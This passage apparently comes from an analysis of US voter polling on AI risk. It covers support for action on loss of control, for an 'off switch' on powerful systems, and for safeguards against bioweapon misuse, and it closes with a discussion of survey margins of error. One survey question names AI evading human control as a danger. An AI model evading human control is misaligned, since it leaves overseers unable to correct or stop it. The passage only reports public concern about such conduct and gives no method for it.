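Of the voters surveyed, 84% agreed that loss of control over increasingly powerful AI is a serious danger and that Congress should ensure a response to it, while 7% disagreed. On a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, 86% were in favor and 6% against. These figures probably overstate support a little, since people tend to agree with survey statements, and an off switch is easy to support when no drawbacks are mentioned. But they show that voters did not need the July break-ins to see loss of control as a problem.

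The survey had no comparable question about misuse. In one question, voters chose between mandatory safeguards and no regulation, under which users would be responsible for anything illegal. The safeguards had to prevent people from using AI to make bioweapons and prevent AI from evading human control, so the question combined both dangers. Voters chose the safeguards by 78% to 8%. It seems that few would be satisfied with punishing the human culprit and leaving the developer alone, although voters who just wanted some regulation had no other option.

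No known survey from after July repeats these questions, so there are no comparable before-and-after polls on either danger. A repeat would also need a large sample to detect a modest change. If each survey had a margin of error of 4.2 points, a change would have to be about 6 points to stand out from chance. Agreement about loss of control would have to rise from 84% to 90%, and it has little room to rise because it is already so high.
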